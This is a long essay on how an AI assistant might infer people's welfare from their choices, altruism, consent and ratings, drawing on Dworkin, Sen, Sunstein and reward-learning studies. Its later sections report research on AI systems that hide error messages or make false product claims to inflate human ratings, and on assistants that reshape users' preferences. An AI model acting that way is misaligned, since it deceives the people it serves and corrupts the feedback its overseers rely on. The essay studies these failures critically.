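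They also tested the idea on simulated people in random three-player games, using four people, who can form four different groups of three. Their main method estimated λ with an error of 0.024, where random guessing would give an error of 1. With the same amount of data from only one group, the error was 0.352. Another of their methods had an error of 0.059 with one group, so data from a single group can sometimes be useful. However, that method assumes the exact pattern of behaviour that generated the data, and it did less well in four-player games.

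Another experiment shows why the separation matters. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a kitchen with one cooking pot. They had different tastes, such as for cooking or delivering dishes, and were slightly hostile to one another, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and whose λ they could set. With data from all three pairs, raising the partner's λ made the remaining chef better off, almost exactly as it would have if the partner had known the chefs' true rewards. When an existing method called MAMQL inferred the rewards, raising λ didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was trying harder to give the chef something the chef didn't want.

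MAMQL failed largely because it had data from only one pair of chefs. Its error, measured by how far the chef's results fell short of the ideal, was 0.450. The new method's error was 0.330 with data from one pair and 0.025 with data from all three pairs, so most of the improvement came from observing the chefs with different partners.

### What a real family would add

These results depend on assumptions that Villin and Dimitrakakis mostly state themselves, and real data would often break them.

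- People know what their companions want. Asha may think that her son is still hungry when he is full, and her sacrifice then reveals her guess about his appetite as well as her concern for him.
- Each person's λ is the same towards everyone. Asha surely cares more about her children than about guests at a wedding, so watching her at the wedding would say little about her λ at home, although it could still reveal her appetite.
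- Everyone chooses equally reliably. Without this, a child who grabs the large plate every time could have a strong preference or just be decisive.
- Neither λ nor people's own rewards change while the observer is watching.

The model also represents concern for others as a weight on their gains, which suits sympathy better than commitment. The polite guest who always takes the second-largest apple is following a rule, not weighing anyone's enjoyment, and no value of λ describes that rule. If Asha believes that a mother should eat last, she may take the small plate even after her children have had all they want, and an observer using the model would then conclude that she isn't hungry.

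Even so, an easy improvement seems to follow from the model. An assistant would learn more about Asha's appetite by recording who was at the table and whether anyone else could have the leftovers than by recording ten times as many plates.

### Counting love twice

Even if the assistant has estimated everyone's own rewards and every λ correctly, it must still decide which of them to use when it divides food among people. If it simply adds up everyone's preferences, the total will include their preferences about other people's shares.

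Suppose a village kitchen has one extra meal, worth 3 to a child and 4 to an elderly neighbour who has no family. The child's two parents each value her gain half as much as she does. Adding up preferences gives the child 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6 and the neighbour 4, so the child gets the meal, though it is worth more to the neighbour. With enough relatives who cared about her gain, the child could get the meal even if it was worth almost nothing to her.

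Adding up preferences that include concern for others can leave a person worse off because she cares. Suppose a meal is worth 4 to Asha and 3 to her child, and she gives her child's gain half the weight of her own. Asha would keep the meal, because 4 is more than 1.5. But an assistant that added up their preferences would give it to the child, because the child's 3 plus Asha's 1.5 is 4.5. If Asha didn't care about her child's gain, the assistant would let her keep the meal, because 4 is more than 3.

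The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this "double counting". BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his 1977 distinction between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Dworkin's example was a law school that excluded black applicants. A white applicant might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that if external preferences count, a person's chances depend partly on "the respect or affection" that others have for him, and he is no longer treated as their equal.

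The legal scholar Howard Chang, who discusses this argument most fully, accepts Dworkin's distinction in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) but thinks the phrase "double counting" assumes what it should prove. Each parent has one set of preferences, and the kitchen counted each set once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin that leaving out the parents' wishes for their child would be undercounting, since it ignores something they care about.

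Hart has a point if the numbers measure happiness. Parents who feel better when their child eats are better off, and an accurate total of everyone's happiness in the village has to include that. But using that total to decide who gets the meal is unfair to the neighbour, who loses out because nobody loves him.

### Leaving some preferences out

A designer could avoid such results by ignoring certain preferences before adding up the rest. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this "laundering preferences", and writers have proposed weaker and stronger filters.

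Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, reprint an essay in which the economist John Harsanyi excludes only "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the sum. Harsanyi, who was a utilitarian, reasoned that utilitarians help others out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. A spiteful man remains a member of the moral community, but his spiteful preferences don't count. Harsanyi had already proposed correcting people's preferences for ignorance and muddled thinking, and he added this filter because malice can survive that correction.

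Dworkin's filter removes both kind and hostile external preferences. For example, the village might also include a man who hates the child's family. His λ towards the child is −1, so he loses 3 if she eats.

| What counts | Total if the child gets the meal | Total if the neighbour gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Every preference | 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 3 = 3 | 4 |
| Everything except hostile preferences (Harsanyi) | 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6 | 4 |
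| Personal preferences only (Dworkin) | 3 | 4 |

The neighbour wins in the top row only because one man's grudge happens to cancel out the parents' love. Harsanyi's filter removes the grudge but keeps the love, which leaves the neighbour at a disadvantage. According to Chang, Harsanyi later came to agree with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

Some utilitarians would rather have no filter. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that cases in which hatred outweighs its victims' suffering are fantasies, because no real Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews was that intense. Chang replies that the wish doesn't have to be intense if enough people share it. If persecution takes 1,000 units of utility from each victim and gives each bigot 1, it increases the total whenever there are more than 1,000 bigots for each victim. Giving hatred a tenth of its normal weight would only raise that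 threshold to 10,000, so Chang thinks a filter has to exclude it completely. He also points to less extreme cases that Hare's argument doesn't rule out, such as xenophobes deciding a vote on immigration that would be close without them.

### What a filter throws away

A filter as strong as Dworkin's discards preferences that come from love or a sense of justice along with those that come from hatred. A rich citizen who wants the poor to have more has an external preference, so the kitchen would ignore it, just as it ignores the preference of the man with the grudge.

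Chang doesn't think justice loses much by this. A utilitarian who counts people's political opinions becomes, "in part, a political pollster", and has to carry out whatever theory of justice is popular, even one he thinks is false. The utilitarian can instead build equal concern for everyone into the way he adds up preferences, so that it doesn't depend on how many people support it. This is a good reply, but it means that the designer's view of justice prevails over everyone else's. Chang also concedes that a utilitarian could count political preferences without contradicting himself.

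The objection about love is harder to answer, and it applies to Asha. Dworkin would ignore even a wish to have less of something so that others can have more, because it depends on an external preference. A planner who followed him would have a reason to give Asha the large plate against her will. Chang thinks this goes too far, and gives the example of people who recycle out of conviction. If the planner ignored the satisfaction they get from it, he would see their work as pure waste and try to reduce it. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who oppose filters, make the same objection using the example of an opera singer who performs mainly because she enjoys pleasing an audience. They argue that on Dworkin's theory she shouldn't be allowed to sing.

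Chang's solution lets people use their moral beliefs and affections to decide about their own lives, but not to strengthen claims on what other people get. Asha may give her child food from her own plate, but her love doesn't entitle the child to the neighbour's meal. The child's own hunger still counts in full, so Asha's love doesn't weaken the child's claim to food either.

This seems the right rule for sharing food between families, but it works poorly for judging how well Asha's own life is going, because her worry about hungry children is part of her life. An assistant that set her λ to 0 for every purpose couldn't explain her distress on a night when she had eaten well and they hadn't. So it needs both her own reward and her λ, and has to use them for different questions.

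The machine must also be able to tell personal preferences from external ones. Dworkin doubted that voting could do so, since a ballot doesn't show whether someone voted from self-interest or contempt. He therefore defended individual rights, such as free speech, as protection against decisions that external preferences had probably influenced. Villin and Dimitrakakis's results suggest that a machine that observes people in varied company could sometimes separate the two better than voting does. But errors in its estimates would then change whose wishes count.

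### Malice, envy and punishment

Harsanyi's narrower filter looks easy to apply, since it only requires finding people with a negative λ and treating their λ as 0. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes such people in experiments, including "money burning" games, where they make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. In the linear model, a person will pay 1 to destroy 3 of someone else's money if her λ is below −1/3.

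Envy can look just like malice in such data. Suppose a woman wishes nobody harm but hates to fall behind. Her reward is her own gain plus half the difference between her gain and her colleague's. This equals 1.5 times her own gain minus 0.5 times the colleague's, so she ranks every outcome just as a malicious person with a λ of −1/3 would. Setting her λ to 0 may still seem reasonable, but it might filter out a legitimate complaint. If her colleague earns more for the same work, her resentment is partly a demand for fair pay.

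Russell lists the preferences of evil people, relative preferences and positional goods among the unsolved problems for machines that act for several people. Positional goods, such as a prestigious address, are ones people value partly because others can't have them. An assistant can't give everyone the best address in town, but it can't just ignore someone's wish for one either, because they may also want the house for its garden.

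Punishment raises a similar difficulty because it can look like spite. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want. This includes vengefulness and hostility to particular groups. An AI could learn spite from people, for example by imitating someone who often retaliates when it does him no good. The organisation suggests filtering such examples out of the training data, or telling the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in conflicts. But it also wants AI systems to be able to punish others for failing to cooperate, and says nobody yet has a good test to tell justified punishment from spite. Some apparent spite is a mistake. People in negotiations often overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss, so they may turn down an offer that would have helped both.

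### Preferences about how other people live

Some external preferences concern what others do rather than what they receive. Asha's mother-in-law may want Asha to eat last because she thinks mothers should, and satisfying that preference could keep Asha hungry. Sen showed in 1970 that such preferences create a conflict between personal liberty and the Pareto principle, which most economists take for granted.

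In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude doesn't want to read it, but is even more upset by the thought of a lewd man enjoying it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would be even more amused if the prude had to. The numbers below are invented to match these preferences.

| | The prude's reward | The lewd man's reward | Total | Total from personal preferences only |
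|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The prude reads it | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| The lewd man reads it | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

If each man may decide what he reads, it is better for the lewd man to read the book than for nobody to, because he wants to. It is also better for nobody to read it than for the prude to, because the prude doesn't want to. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, and the Pareto principle says that whatever everyone prefers is better. The three judgements form a cycle, so no option is best. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle must be given up in cases like this. Counting only personal preferences also breaks the cycle, and the lewd man gets the book, but this overrides a preference that both men share.

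The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people trade their rights. The prude can agree to read the book if the lewd man promises not to, and both then get what they prefer. Sen replied that such trades always sacrifice personal liberty to meddling, that the lewd man couldn't check whether the prude had read the book, and that either man might refuse the deal because he believed in minding his own business. Chang sides with Gibbard, arguing that if either man refuses, they don't both prefer the trade, so the Pareto principle no longer requires it.

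Gibbard's solution requires the two men to make the agreement themselves, which a machine could easily miss. An assistant that inferred both rankings and gave the book to the prude would impose a deal that neither man had made, and it wouldn't find out if one of them objected to such deals. It is safer to let each man choose his own reading and leave them to bargain if they want to.

Sen and Williams mention giving someone's wishes about his own reading more weight than his wishes about other people's, which is less drastic than a filter. That would suit the mother-in-law's preferences. She may know something useful about the family's food, so the assistant needn't ignore her opinions, but they shouldn't override Asha's about Asha's own dinner.

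### One reward model for many raters

Chatbot designers usually pool comparisons from many people and train one reward model on them. They rarely choose a filter or a weight for each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the answers depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater is or whom she has in mind. They call this information hidden context.

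In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are rich and value the information at −1 because they slightly dislike the extra text, while the other 20% value it at 10. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But 80% of users vote against it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

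Here, counting external preferences would help the disadvantaged. A rich student who gave a poorer one's gain a weight of more than 0.1 would vote for the information, and if three in eight rich students did so, the vote would be tied. Concern for others can therefore partly make up for the fact that comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Asking raters to consider only themselves would remove this benefit along with the double counting. But relying on raters' kindness has the weakness Dworkin identified, since it would do nothing for students the majority disliked.

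With more than two options, the result also depends on how the training procedure combines the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. They assume unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose a village kitchen is choosing among three plans: extra food for children, equal shares, and extra food for the old. Sixty percent of the raters care most about children and rank the plans in the order listed. The other 40% prefer equal shares, then extra food for the old, then extra food for children.

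| | Against the children's plan | Against equal shares | Against the old people's plan | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's plan | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Equal shares | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Old people's plan | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Equal shares gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers the children's plan. Many people would welcome this compromise, but the designers never chose it, and raters can easily overturn it. If the 60% pretend to like equal shares least, its Borda count drops to 40%, and the children's plan wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

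*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work and describes other ways technical choices can settle such disagreements. Many developers replace each split vote with the majority's verdict before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and the children's plan comes first with two. Adding reworded versions of an option can also matter. If the list included three paraphrases of the children's plan, and raters were evenly split between the versions, each version would have a Borda count of 54% and equal shares only 52%. This could easily happen by accident, because chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer. The paper describes a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

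A reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. This can happen because the model scores all answers with the same limited set of parameters, so fitting other comparisons may reverse the order of these two.

Better training can't fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use comparisons with hidden context to recover how options rank by average benefit. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater instead of one can be enough to identify the different types of people in the population. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

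Another approach is to make the disagreement visible. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They used a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others how harmless. One version of the method attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on both kinds of judgement, compared with 11% for helpfulness alone and 23% for harmlessness alone. Scoring answers by the bottom of their range also made another version less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots. Its rate was 13%, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, and it was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

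Asha's ratings can have hidden context even if nobody else uses the assistant. On most evenings she may rate dinner as a mother, and when her children are away she may rate it for herself. A single reward model would blend the two. A model that gave a range of scores might show that some unseen factor makes her ratings of small dinners vary, but it couldn't identify that factor. The assistant could learn much more by asking separately whether the dinner was enough for the children and whether it was enough for her.

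## Consent and approval as evidence that a person is well served

Suppose the assistant stops guessing and asks Asha whether it may go on serving her small meals, and she says yes. Her consent affects what the assistant may do. It may also be evidence that small meals are good for her, but consent can give the assistant permission without being evidence of that.

### Permission and evidence

A woman agrees to give a kidney to her brother. The surgeon has explained the risks, and she has had weeks to change her mind. Her consent allows the surgeon to perform an operation that would otherwise be a serious assault, but nobody takes it as evidence that losing a kidney is good for her health, since she accepted the risk for her brother's sake.

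Consent can also be needed as permission when it isn't needed as evidence of what would serve a person well. A dentist with excellent evidence that a patient needs a filling still must not drill if the patient refuses.

A person's permission covers a particular act by a particular person, and she can give it for a bad reason or for none. How strongly her consent indicates that she is well served depends on why she gave it. When a company trains a program on thousands of users' ratings, it uses the ratings only as evidence. Asha's five-star rating doesn't authorise anyone to serve small meals to other women, so if the program does so, the company has to defend the inference that small meals are good for those women.

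### From approval to welfare in four premises

The inference from a person's approval to her welfare can be set out as follows.

1. She knew what she was approving.
2. She was free to refuse.
3. The standards she judged by are her own.
4. She was judging whether it was good for her.
5. So her approval is good evidence that it was good for her.

Even if all four premises hold, approval shows only that an offer is better than the alternatives. If Asha would get no food by refusing the meal plan, her approval shows that the plan is better than nothing. Her freedom to refuse therefore adds much to the evidence only if she has a decent alternative.

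Adaptation makes the third premise false. If Asha has learned to want little, she is judging the meal by a standard that dropped to match the food she could get, even if she knows what is in the meal, is free to send it back and is thinking only of herself. Adaptation can also weaken the first premise if she does not know how much other women with her workload eat.

The fourth premise fails when a person approves of something out of concern for others. If Asha is leaving food for her children, she may be well informed, free to refuse and sure of her standards. But she is judging whether the meal plan is good for the family, so her approval is weak evidence that it is good for her.

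Consent forms mostly address the first two premises, by giving people information and a way to decline, so Asha could sign one truthfully in either case. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) recommends a somewhat stricter rule for regulators, who should presume in favour of respecting people's "self-regarding choices" if those choices are well informed and sufficiently free from biases. This rule excludes a mother choosing for her children, but it may not exclude a woman who has learned to want little, because she may have made no mistake in her reasoning.

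### A wife who says she is content

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a case, quoted in Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives*, in which the third and fourth premises both look false. A wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job, counting her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She seldom forms interests or values of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. She is happy and takes pride in serving him.

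If a woman's preferences mostly follow her husband's, then when she says that a move suits her, she is mostly reporting that it suits him. An assistant that faithfully served her preferences would in effect be working for her husband.

It is harder to say what is wrong when a servile person insists that she is content. Hill (1991), in *Servility and self-respect*, admits that if submissive people sacrifice only their own interests, the rest of us seem to have no right to complain. He suggests that people may have duties to themselves, including a duty not to be servile. Revisiting this argument in *Self-respect reconsidered*, another chapter of the same book, he explains that a servile person either doesn't know she has the same basic rights as everyone else or values them too little. On this view, her happiness doesn't answer the complaint, because the complaint is about how she regards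 her own rights.

Garnett thinks the problem lies in the wife's relationship with her husband. She treats his wanting something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber's victim does the same, since she would hand over her ring as readily as her purse if he asked for it. But the wife supplies the reason herself, without the threat that a robber has to make. In Garnett's view, she may have chosen this life autonomously, but she has less autonomy within it.

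A simpler diagnosis is that her wishes aren't really hers. Garnett replies that she may have thought about and endorsed them, and may have acquired them the way everyone acquires basic values. Other philosophers argue that she lacks autonomy because her values are mistaken, but they then have to explain why having mistaken values means failing to govern oneself.

Garnett's reply is a problem for the third premise, because the wife's standards may be as much her own as anyone's. An observer interested in her welfare could change the premise to require that her standards be a good measure of how well her life is going, but then he needs a view about what makes a life go well. If contentment is all that matters, she is doing fine. If friends and projects of her own also matter, her approval is poor evidence, because she gives them so little weight.

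Many feminist philosophers are wary of overriding women's judgements in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Uma Narayan's work on the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women acknowledge that this severely limits their education and movement, but they value the propriety and social standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", and counts a normal adult's choice as autonomous if nobody has coerced her and she has no serious impairment. These women's approval is better evidence than the deferential wife's, because they can say what they are giving up and why they think it worthwhile.

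Asha's devotion to her children is different from deference. Garnett distinguishes acting on what someone wants from acting on what is good for them, and gives the example of a woman whose elderly father wants to move in with her but would be better off in a care home. An obedient daughter would take him in, while a daughter acting purely from love would refuse. Garnett doesn't think a parent who puts her baby's interests far above her own lacks autonomy.

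The reason Asha eats little affects what would help. If she is leaving food that her children need, she can eat more once there is enough for everyone. If she is doing what her mother-in-law wants, more food may not change anything, but she would take a large plate as soon as her mother-in-law wanted her to.

### Being glad afterwards

People sometimes misjudge an offer in advance, so it may seem better to ask them later. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler recommended presenting choices in ways that lead people to choose better without removing any options, such as listing a cafeteria's healthy dishes first. Their stated aim, which the economist Robert Sugden quotes, was to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

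In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) restates this as a test by which a nudge is legitimate if the person would agree to it afterwards, given time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no irrational thinking.

In 2019, Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul pointed out that a choice can create the standard by which a person later judges it. Pettigrew describes a man who would rather stay childless because he values his time with friends, his volunteering and his spare money. The government nudges him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child, as he had predicted, and now much prefers being a parent. He approves of the nudge, but only because it changed what he wanted. An AI system can gain approval in the same way. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and ends up truly satisfied with unhealthy food because the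 assistant has soothed her worries about it.

Expecting to be glad of a decision can be a bad reason to make it, even when the decision is one's own. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will probably love the child she has and not wish for a different one. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but she should still wait.

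One remedy is to require a person's approval both before and after an intervention. That would rule out nudging the man into parenthood, but Pettigrew argues that this test fails too. Like the ParetoUD rule, it would also let Asha veto a larger meal if she has learned to want little.

Some people would be content whatever happened. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes them from people who already know what they want and people who lack self-control. In an exchange with Sugden, he discusses Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sugden's summary that any nudge that changes Thomas's decision makes him better off, as judged by himself. A nudge in either direction therefore meets the standard,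 so it can't help the doctor choose between them.

Sugden accuses Thaler and Sunstein of switching between two interpretations of their standard in *Nudge*, and argues that the book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. In cases like Thomas's, he took the standard to refer to the "latent" preferences that people supposedly have beneath their mistakes, an idea he thinks psychology doesn't support. Sunstein replied that the standard refers to the judgements the person actually makes afterwards, but this interpretation leads to the problem with Thomas.

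Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no unique answer for some life-changing decisions. They suggest that welfare considerations might settle these cases. That may be right, but anyone who weighs them is no longer relying only on the person's own judgement.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Later approval is more informative when a choice doesn't change the person's standards. For example, someone who needs an 8K television still needs one after buying the wrong set. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses purchases like this to study chatbots that give shopping advice.

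Researchers trained two versions of a chatbot, with another language model playing the customer. One learned from ratings the customer gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings the customer gave after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two versions with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products' features only by asking the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy a product and rated the chatbot. Buyers then found out whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

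| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the person paid. By this measure, people who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

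The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. A chatbot can improve its immediate ratings by raising people's hopes, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. It can't improve hindsight ratings this way if the simulation ignores what the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words don't affect the simulation's errors.

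The study suits hindsight unusually well because the researchers gave each participant a requirement and could check whether the product met it. Asha's dinner has no such requirement. If she rated it again the next morning, she might give five stars because she is used to being hungry, or because her children slept well. Poor nutrition can also take months to do noticeable harm, whereas the shoppers learned the outcome within minutes.

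### Raters who can't see everything

Sometimes the rater never learns the outcome. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. The user sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

In their model, someone who sees an observation o rates it by what she thinks probably happened:

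value of o to the rater = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

Here s is a possible course of events, G(s) is its true value to her, and B(s | o) is the probability she gives it after seeing o. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and no attempt is worth 0. If she sees an error message, she values the result at −5. If she sees nothing and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she values it at −0.5. Hiding the message raises her rating by 4.5, but the true value of the result is still −5.

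Ordinary training treats her ratings as if she had seen everything, so it favours whatever looks best to her. Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases in which events completely determine what the rater sees. They compare a system that is best by her ratings but not in fact with one that is best in fact but not by her ratings. The first must do at least one of two things:

- *Deceptive inflation*: it makes her overestimate its results more than the second system does, and so looks better.
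- *Overjustification*: it makes her underestimate its results less, but does worse overall.

Overjustification can be entirely honest. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead describes the work in so much detail that they have no time left to plan. Similarly, Asha's assistant might send her long reports on its bargain-hunting that she would rather not read.

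Designers can try to correct for what raters don't see. In four simulated tests, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that accounted for the rater's observations and beliefs. Ordinary training never produced the best policy, while the corrected version produced it in three of the four tests. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify what the rater valued. They didn't in one of the three successful tests either, and Lang and colleagues put that success down to luck.

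The correction also requires designers to know what raters believe about things they can't see. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about these beliefs do little harm if the ratings are otherwise informative enough, but real raters' beliefs may be hard to estimate even roughly.

Hindsight and better models of raters help with the first premise, that the person knew what she was approving, but not with the third or fourth. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater has a fixed reward function, so their method would recover the standards Asha has now, including any that hardship has lowered. If she rates dinner on her children's behalf, it would recover how much she values their dinner as well as her own.

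### Consent that nobody gave

Pettigrew points out that Thaler and Sunstein's test is hypothetical. Nobody can rid a person of every bias and then ask her opinion, so whoever plans the nudge has to work out what she would say.

In the 1970s, discussing John Rawls's theory of justice, Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all, not even a weak one. Suppose a man would sell his painting for $100 on Monday because he doesn't know it is valuable, and on Tuesday he learns what it is worth. A buyer can't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

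This is a good objection to treating hypothetical consent as permission, but a weaker one to treating it as evidence. If Asha would choose a larger meal once she knew how much food she needed, that is some reason to think the meal would be good for her, and to offer it. Her hypothetical choice doesn't entitle the assistant to hide extra oil in her food after she has asked it not to.

Emergencies look like an exception, since surgeons operate on unconscious patients who would presumably agree. A defender of Dworkin can reply that the patient's urgent need justifies the operation. Her likely wishes still matter, because they help the surgeon understand what she values. If she carries a card refusing blood transfusions, the surgeon has her actual decision and doesn't need to guess.

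Hypothetical consent also depends on how the planner imagines the person. Pettigrew considers a nudge that raises a man's monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Without the nudge, he would stay at £140, because he cares much less about his life in retirement than about his life now. If that attitude is irrational, the planner should imagine him without it, and he would probably approve of the nudge. If it is merely one of his preferences, the planner should keep it, and he might not approve. Philosophers and economists disagree about which it is, so whether the planner concludes that he would consent may depend on the planner's own theory of rationality.

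Pettigrew thinks planners should consider whether people would be glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they would be glad of the resulting choice. Some people would rather make their own mistakes than have someone steer them, so they might be glad to have saved more but resent the nudge.

### Why it may be right to defer anyway

One strong reason to respect consent, even where it is weak evidence of welfare, is that making choices may be part of living well. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that well-being consists largely in successfully taking part in worthwhile activities, so a government couldn't provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He also accepts that people's preferences may be adaptations to oppression. These views are compatible because a person's part in a decision can matter even if her preferences are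 an unreliable guide to what is good for her. An assistant that planned perfect meals for Asha without ever consulting her would still take away her part in choosing them.

Telling people that their consent doesn't count can also harm them. Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, describe a dilemma for survivors of sexual wrongs, who may have to give up either their belief that the experience was wrong or their view of themselves as able to consent. Separating permission from evidence avoids a similar dilemma for Asha, because the assistant can treat her as fully able to decide about her dinner and still doubt that it is enough for her.

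Overriding people's choices for their own good also has a poor record. Well into the 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, believing the news would harm them. Governments in Australia and Canada took Indigenous children from their families and said this was for the children's benefit. Paternalism sometimes works, and laws requiring seat belts have saved many lives. But these examples show that people with power over others can be confident and badly wrong about what is good for them.

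Deprived people have particular reason to worry about paternalism. Some philosophers hold that nobody can be autonomous under oppression. Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that such views have perverse results when people use autonomy to limit paternalism. If only autonomous people are entitled to make their own mistakes, oppressed people lose that entitlement because others have oppressed them.

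Sugden's alternative is to give people more opportunities rather than judge their welfare. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he argues that it is in people's interest to be able to get whatever they might turn out to want, even if their preferences are unstable or inconsistent. One set of options offers more opportunity than another if it includes everything in the other and at least one more option. An economist can apply this standard without knowing what anyone prefers.

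By this standard, putting large plates in Asha's cupboard and enough food in the kitchen improves her position, even if she never takes a large plate. The assistant leaves that choice to her and doesn't have to find out whether she has a small appetite or has learned to want little. It also can't use her modest requests as an excuse to provide less.

However, more options don't always make people better off. Kőszegi and Rabin's dieter was happier in a house without candy. Sugden would reply that a responsible person regards her later choices as her own, including those she now hopes she won't make. He also doubts that people want as much help with self-control as advocates of nudging suppose. This is a reasonable defence of leaving candy available to the dieter, but it doesn't show that she will be happier with it in the house.

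Sugden's standard also can't rank two sets of options if each contains something the other lacks. With a limited budget, the assistant may have to choose between more food for Asha and better food for her children, and it can't use the standard to decide which to buy.

The deferential wife is a harder case because she could have every opportunity her husband has and still choose whatever he wanted. Sugden's standard gives no grounds for saying that her life lacks anything, but Hill would say that she still fails to value her own rights.

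## Preferences people would have with better information and conditions

If Asha approves of small meals because she lacks information or has never had better ones, an assistant could correct her preferences before trying to satisfy them. It would then serve her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want with better information, reasoning or circumstances. The corrections could range from ignoring a few of her choices to imagining what she would want if she had been raised differently.

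### Leaving out impaired choices

Bernheim and Rangel propose a small correction that needs no theory of what people really want. They define a person's welfare by her choices, and follow those choices wherever the choices agree. They describe each choice situation by its options and an "ancillary condition", which is any feature of the setting, such as the order of a menu, that may affect what she picks but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on her behalf. She unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never picks y when x is available.

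This ranking can't be circular, even if her choices are. Suppose she never took bread when she could have soup, soup when she could have rice, or rice when she could have bread. If she were offered all three, she would have to refuse them all. But the theory assumes she always picks something, so at least one of these three patterns can't hold.

The ranking often leaves two options unranked. A shopper may take strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leave with nothing when there are thirty. Her choices then don't unambiguously favour either taking the jam or leaving with nothing. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking that never overrules a choice is even less informative.

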